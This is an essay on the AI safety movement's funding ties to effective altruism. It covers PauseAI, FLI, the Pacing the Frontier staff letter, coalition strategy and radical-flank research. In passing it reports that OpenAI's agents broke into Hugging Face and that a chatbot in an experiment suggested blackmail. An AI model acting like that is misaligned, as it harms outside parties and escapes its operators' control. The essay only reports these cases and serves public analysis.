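| PauseAI | Joep Meindertsma | Donors worried about AI | Mostly volunteers | To prevent catastrophe by pausing AI | Mixed on staff, and probably on funders |
| ControlAI | Andrea Miotti | Unclear | Campaigners | To keep AI under human control | Depends on the funders |
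| Mathematical AI Safety Institute | Jacob Tsimerman | Unclear | Mathematicians | To bring mathematicians into safety research | Yes on founder, unclear on funders |
| Pacing the Frontier letter | AI company staff, with two non-profits | One non-profit has EA-linked donors | Staff of rival companies | To make a slowdown possible | Mixed |
| Coalition of Concerned AI Staff | Pamela Mishkin | Unclear | AI company staff | To hold chief executives to their promises | Too new to judge |

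### Governments and scientists

The British institute comes closest to being organised entirely outside EA. Rishi Sunak's government created it in 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, to test powerful models for dangers to the public. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* recounts that it hired leading researchers away from AI companies and that other countries set up similar institutes. Its closest ties to EA are through its staff. Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, had earlier co-founded a centre on AI governance within Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. EA's researchers had also been warning about AI for years before ministers took an interest. The institute is therefore good evidence that a government can do this work, but weaker evidence that one would have thought of it without the movement.

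Governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which reviews what advanced AI can do and how it could go wrong. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, and about 30 governments nominated experts to advise him. This spreads control over the conclusions much more widely than a grant panel in California would. But a review can't be more independent than the research it reviews. If EA's donors paid for many of the studies on whether AI systems deceive people, their choices will influence what the report can say about deception. Bengio's own research non-profit, LawZero, also took money from Open Philanthropy after he became chair.

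The Mathematical AI Safety Institute looks more like the search for asteroids, because a profession is offering skills it already has. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. According to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, Tsimerman hoped to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to have 30 to 100 that September. Alexander suggested the institute to mathematicians wondering what AI had left for them to do. Mathematicians who apply for that reason needn't share EA's ethics. But many effective altruists read the blog, so some of the applicants it attracts may already know the field.

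### The Future of Life Institute and its allies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began in 2014, with founders including Tallinn and the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre. Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it more than $600 million worth of other cryptocurrency in 2021. Tuna and Moskovitz, EA's largest donors, gave only $1 million, so they have had little power over FLI. But FLI is not fully separate from EA, because Tallinn is one of AI safety's main funders and Buterin has also supported EA causes.

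FLI has been unusually good at finding allies with no connection to EA. In March 2026 it signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) with the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and a conservative think tank on families. FLI and the youth campaign group Encode AI also appear alongside unions and civil rights groups on an Economic Policy Institute statement about AI and workers. Aguirre later co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition with the businessman Frank McCourt and others. The coalition has more than 50 member organisations.

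Not all of these allies fear extinction. A teachers' union can sign a declaration about keeping humans in charge because its members worry about software marking essays. It may still support a law that also reduces catastrophic risk, but it may not stay if the campaign turns to a treaty on superintelligence.

### Organising inside the companies

AI company staff have organised before. Engadget reported that workers, including former employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, asked the companies not to punish people for raising safety concerns and to provide an anonymous way to raise them. After several chief executives agreed in September 2026 to pace AI development, Pamela Mishkin organised the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to hold them to it. Cassie Pritchard was trying to start a labour union focused on safety.

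A union could be independent of EA's donors, which few AI safety groups are. If 1,000 members each paid $50 a month, it would have $600,000 a year. Its members would still depend on the AI companies for their wages and shares, so they might hesitate to support a slowdown that cost them both.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

The largest effort by company staff so far is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026. The signatories wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Because no company or country wanted to do so alone, the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "deliberately" pacing frontier AI development.

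The signatories came from rival companies and included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list as it stood that day, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 (47%) were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By the next day, Fortune (2026) was reporting more than 1,200 signatories.

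Most employees didn't sign. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a rough count based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's roughly 5,600 employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of about 10,500 at OpenAI and 1.9% of about 10,200 at Google DeepMind. On these figures, Anthropic's employees were nearly four times as likely to sign as those at the other two companies combined. Anthropic's old ties to EA might help explain this, but its chief executive and several co-founders had also signed, which made signing safer for other employees, and the company has always attracted people who worry about safety.

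Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter. In October The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, traced both to EA and said they were part of a "premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, had opened an account on EA's forum in 2015, spoken at an EA conference in 2016 and worked as a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Encode's donors included FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

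The case against Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, was much weaker. He had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress, and had donated to a political fund whose main donor was a group funded largely by Anthropic. The Review didn't mention that Adler and Hedley had both worked at OpenAI, which could explain their interest in how AI companies behave. It also wrongly described the letter as a call to slow AI down.

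The Review's method would also link the Review itself to AI risk campaigning, because Peter Thiel co-founded the newspaper in 1987 and was later the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute. That connection doesn't show that the newspaper's student reporters want to stop superintelligence.

Hedley's history and Encode's donors do matter, because they mean the letter isn't an example of what company staff can organise without help from EA's network. They may also help to explain its timing. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and collecting more than 1,100 signatures at rival companies within a week would have been hard without some preparation.

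One signatory was a network engineer at Meta, and people at the AI companies had been worrying before the attack. In June Anthropic had called on the major AI companies to consider a coordinated pause, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Sam Altman, who usually favours faster development, said the attack was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

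The signatories gave many different reasons in their public comments. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of training for Anthropic's models, wrote that the models were doing more of the work every month. Alex Zhao of OpenAI was most afraid of an arms race with China. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic mentioned jobs, democratic institutions and the environment, while Ullas Gargi of Meta wanted a treaty like the one that protected the ozone layer. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind came into the field partly through EA, but his comment that a change of pace might be necessary and would take preparation contained nothing specific to EA.

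These comments can't show for certain why people signed, because only 70 people had left one and they were writing for the public. An effective altruist who cared mainly about the distant future might have mentioned cyberattacks instead. But there probably weren't enough effective altruists to account for the letter's support. Even if a quarter of the signatories were effective altruists, a higher share than Ben West estimated for the companies' trust and safety teams, about 850 other people signed. An anonymous survey could ask signatories why they signed and whether they consider themselves effective altruists.

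The vague wording also let people sign for different reasons. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good if people did it carelessly, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's break-ins or machines replacing humanity. Zvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate, but thought it was necessary to get so many signatures.

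### Whether AI safety should become a mass movement

Company staff can put pressure on their employers, but most politicians would rather hear from voters. In September 2025, Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that trying to organise voters would probably do more harm than good.

His first premise was that AI safety's demands change too quickly. Volunteers commit to a particular demand, and switching to another can feel like a betrayal. Britain's Leave campaign united people with very different grievances behind one policy, but it would have been hard to move them to another. AI policy changes much faster, so a movement formed around stopping AI development at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed limit on the computing power used to train a model, would already be out of date.

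Leicht also thought that AI campaigners would have no clear way to tell whether they were winning, because nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because they can see whether fewer people die. Without such a measure, he expected AI campaigners to drift towards whatever their supporters already disliked about technology companies.

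He feared that building a movement would damage support that already existed. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against barring states from regulating AI, partly because conservatives such as Steve Bannon had convinced senators that the opposition was real. If AI safety donors had been paying to organise that opposition, the other side could have dismissed it as fake. The argument over who had founded Humans First largely matched his prediction.

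Leicht preferred narrow groups with a clear constituency, such as workers or artists. His favourite example was Encode, which combined its work on AI with a campaign against AI-generated images of child abuse. Less than a year later, Encode helped organise the Pacing the Frontier letter, and The Stanford Review tried to identify its donors. A narrow group may be harder to discredit than a broad movement, but evidently it isn't safe from scrutiny of its funding.

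PauseAI has the best answer to his first premise. Joep Meindertsma founded it in the Netherlands in May 2023, according to Longterm Wiki, and it has one demand, a worldwide pause on the most advanced AI under a binding treaty. That demand doesn't depend on which model or threshold matters this year. Da Rui and Fournes, two of its organisers, argue in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that politicians often accept the case for action but hear nothing about it from voters. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI's conference in Brussels that she agreed with the group but needed more public support.

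Da Rui and Fournes also say they would back a better measure than a pause if one appeared. That is sensible, but Leicht thinks volunteers won't follow this kind of switch.

PauseAI reports spending less than $600,000 since 2023, which is less than Coefficient Giving committed to AI on an average day in 2025. With that money it built a presence in more than 15 countries and held a 300-person protest in London, which it says was the largest on AI safety so far. That is a lot of organising for the money, but a protest of that size would probably put little pressure on most governments.

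### Reaching people who worry about jobs

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026, takes nearly the opposite view to Leicht, though it too starts from the movement's weak public support. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March drew at most a couple of hundred people, and in a Seismic Foundation survey every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. But the public was already angry, and in one NBC News poll AI had a worse net rating among voters than ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency.

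The article argues that campaigners should start with people who fear for their jobs, their children or their privacy. Alex McCoy, who worked on the left-wing side of Humans First, told Transformer that Congress would pass some AI legislation either way, and that the people who had organised would shape it. He also thinks the people AI has already harmed will fight hardest. Many of their complaints have the same source as the larger danger, which is that a few companies are making decisions for everyone with little outside control.

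The best objection is that a coalition can easily trade away the concern its members rank last. Congress might offer unions money for retraining and parents a law on chatbots, in return for dropping the demand for tests of the most dangerous models. Every other member would have won something, but the chance of a catastrophe would not change. Some demands could even get in the way. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, cited data centres' water use as an issue on which the two sides disagree about the facts.

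Transformer replies that existential risk already comes last among priorities, so its campaigners may need allies to get any attention at all. This argument is convincing when one measure helps everybody. For example, an independent inspector with access to an AI company's unreleased models could check both whether they are safe for children and whether they could help someone make a weapon. The argument is much less convincing for a ban on new data centres in one state, which might only move the work to another.

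### Buying an audience

ControlAI, a British non-profit, has tried to reach the same people through other people's videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* gives its audience figures:

| Video | Views |
|---|---|
| Everything on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 | Just over 8,000 |
| One paid collaboration on YouTube | 1.6 million |
| One sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow | 1.8 million |

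The paid collaboration alone had about 200 times as many views as ControlAI's own videos. FLI has funded 30 similar media projects and said it planned to spend $100,000 a month on them.

View counts are a weak measure of support, because someone can watch a video about extinction and then do nothing. Even Hank Green, SciShow's host, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. Chasing views can also distort the message. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail, and it flopped. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

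Until ControlAI's audience knows who its main funders are, critics can also plausibly describe its sponsored videos as another campaign by the same few billionaires, which is the charge that worries Leicht. The Inquirer names ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, but not its donors.

### The split in PauseAI

PauseAI's website once listed PauseAI US among its national chapters, with Holly Elmore as director. By September 2026 the American group and PauseAI Global had separated, "acrimoniously" according to Alexander. He sided with the global organisation and called the Americans hostile and annoying, though not monsters. Da Rui and Fournes say only that the two groups have different leaders and approaches.

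PauseAI US and PauseAI Global seem to want somewhat different movements. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that the group welcomes people who worry about AI for any reason, provided they accept its proposals. PauseAI Global wants to keep its members focused on catastrophic risk and is wary of general hostility to AI. This looks like a smaller version of the argument between Leicht and Transformer. But personal quarrels can split a group even when its members agree on strategy, and outsiders can't tell how much the difference in strategy mattered here.

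The split also makes PauseAI harder to place in the table. Elmore, who founded the American group, came from EA and used to work at Rethink Priorities, but she has since become one of EA's sharper critics. PauseAI wants to represent ordinary voters and would be more convincing if they funded it, but PauseAI Global addressed its latest appeal for money to the AI safety community, where EA's donors are strongest.

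### What radicals do for moderates

Leicht's last worry was that the public would hold the behaviour of extreme campaigners against the experts. Extreme campaigners could also help the experts by making them look reasonable. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 people in all.

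Each participant read about one campaign group, and the researchers varied whether its aims and its tactics were moderate or radical. In the animal rights experiment, the group with moderate tactics held peaceful marches. The group with radical tactics blocked traffic and threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks, and some of its members advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

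| Response to the moderate group | After a group with radical tactics | After a group with moderate tactics | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights | 5.25 | 5.01 | 0.14 |
| Support, climate | 73.15 | 69.31 | 0.14 |
| Willingness to act, climate | 53.13 | 48.88 | 0.13 |

The radicals' tactics helped the moderates slightly. The gap was 0.14 standard deviations, which means that a random person who had read about the radicals would support the moderate group more than a random person who hadn't about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by about half a standard deviation, more than three times the moderates' gain.

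In the experiments, radical aims had no clear effect on support for the moderate group. PauseAI has a radical demand but forbids illegal tactics, so the experiments give no good reason to think that its call for a worldwide pause makes a modest testing law look more acceptable. They are more relevant to Stop AI, a separate group whose members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

The design also favoured the result because people read about both groups within minutes, when it was easy to compare them. Simpson and colleagues warn that after a longer gap, people may be more likely to judge the moderates by what they remember of the radicals, and that opponents can cancel the benefit by deliberately linking the two groups. People also already know roughly what animal rights campaigners want, whereas someone who first hears of AI safety through news of a road blockade may assume that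 everyone in the field behaves that way.

Other evidence is mixed. Insulate Britain blocked major roads and was unpopular, but researchers at Social Change Lab credit it with drawing attention to home insulation, which helped more moderate groups. Opponents of AI safety have already begun making the kind of link that Simpson and colleagues describe. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that both groups were facing questions about the attack, and OpenAI's head of global affairs blamed the rhetoric of "doomers".

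Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates when the public sees the two as clearly separate. He doubts that this can happen in AI safety, where the same donors may fund both. Organisations can distance themselves from radicals, but it takes some effort. The Center for AI Safety parted with its new head of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would want to shut the laboratories down.
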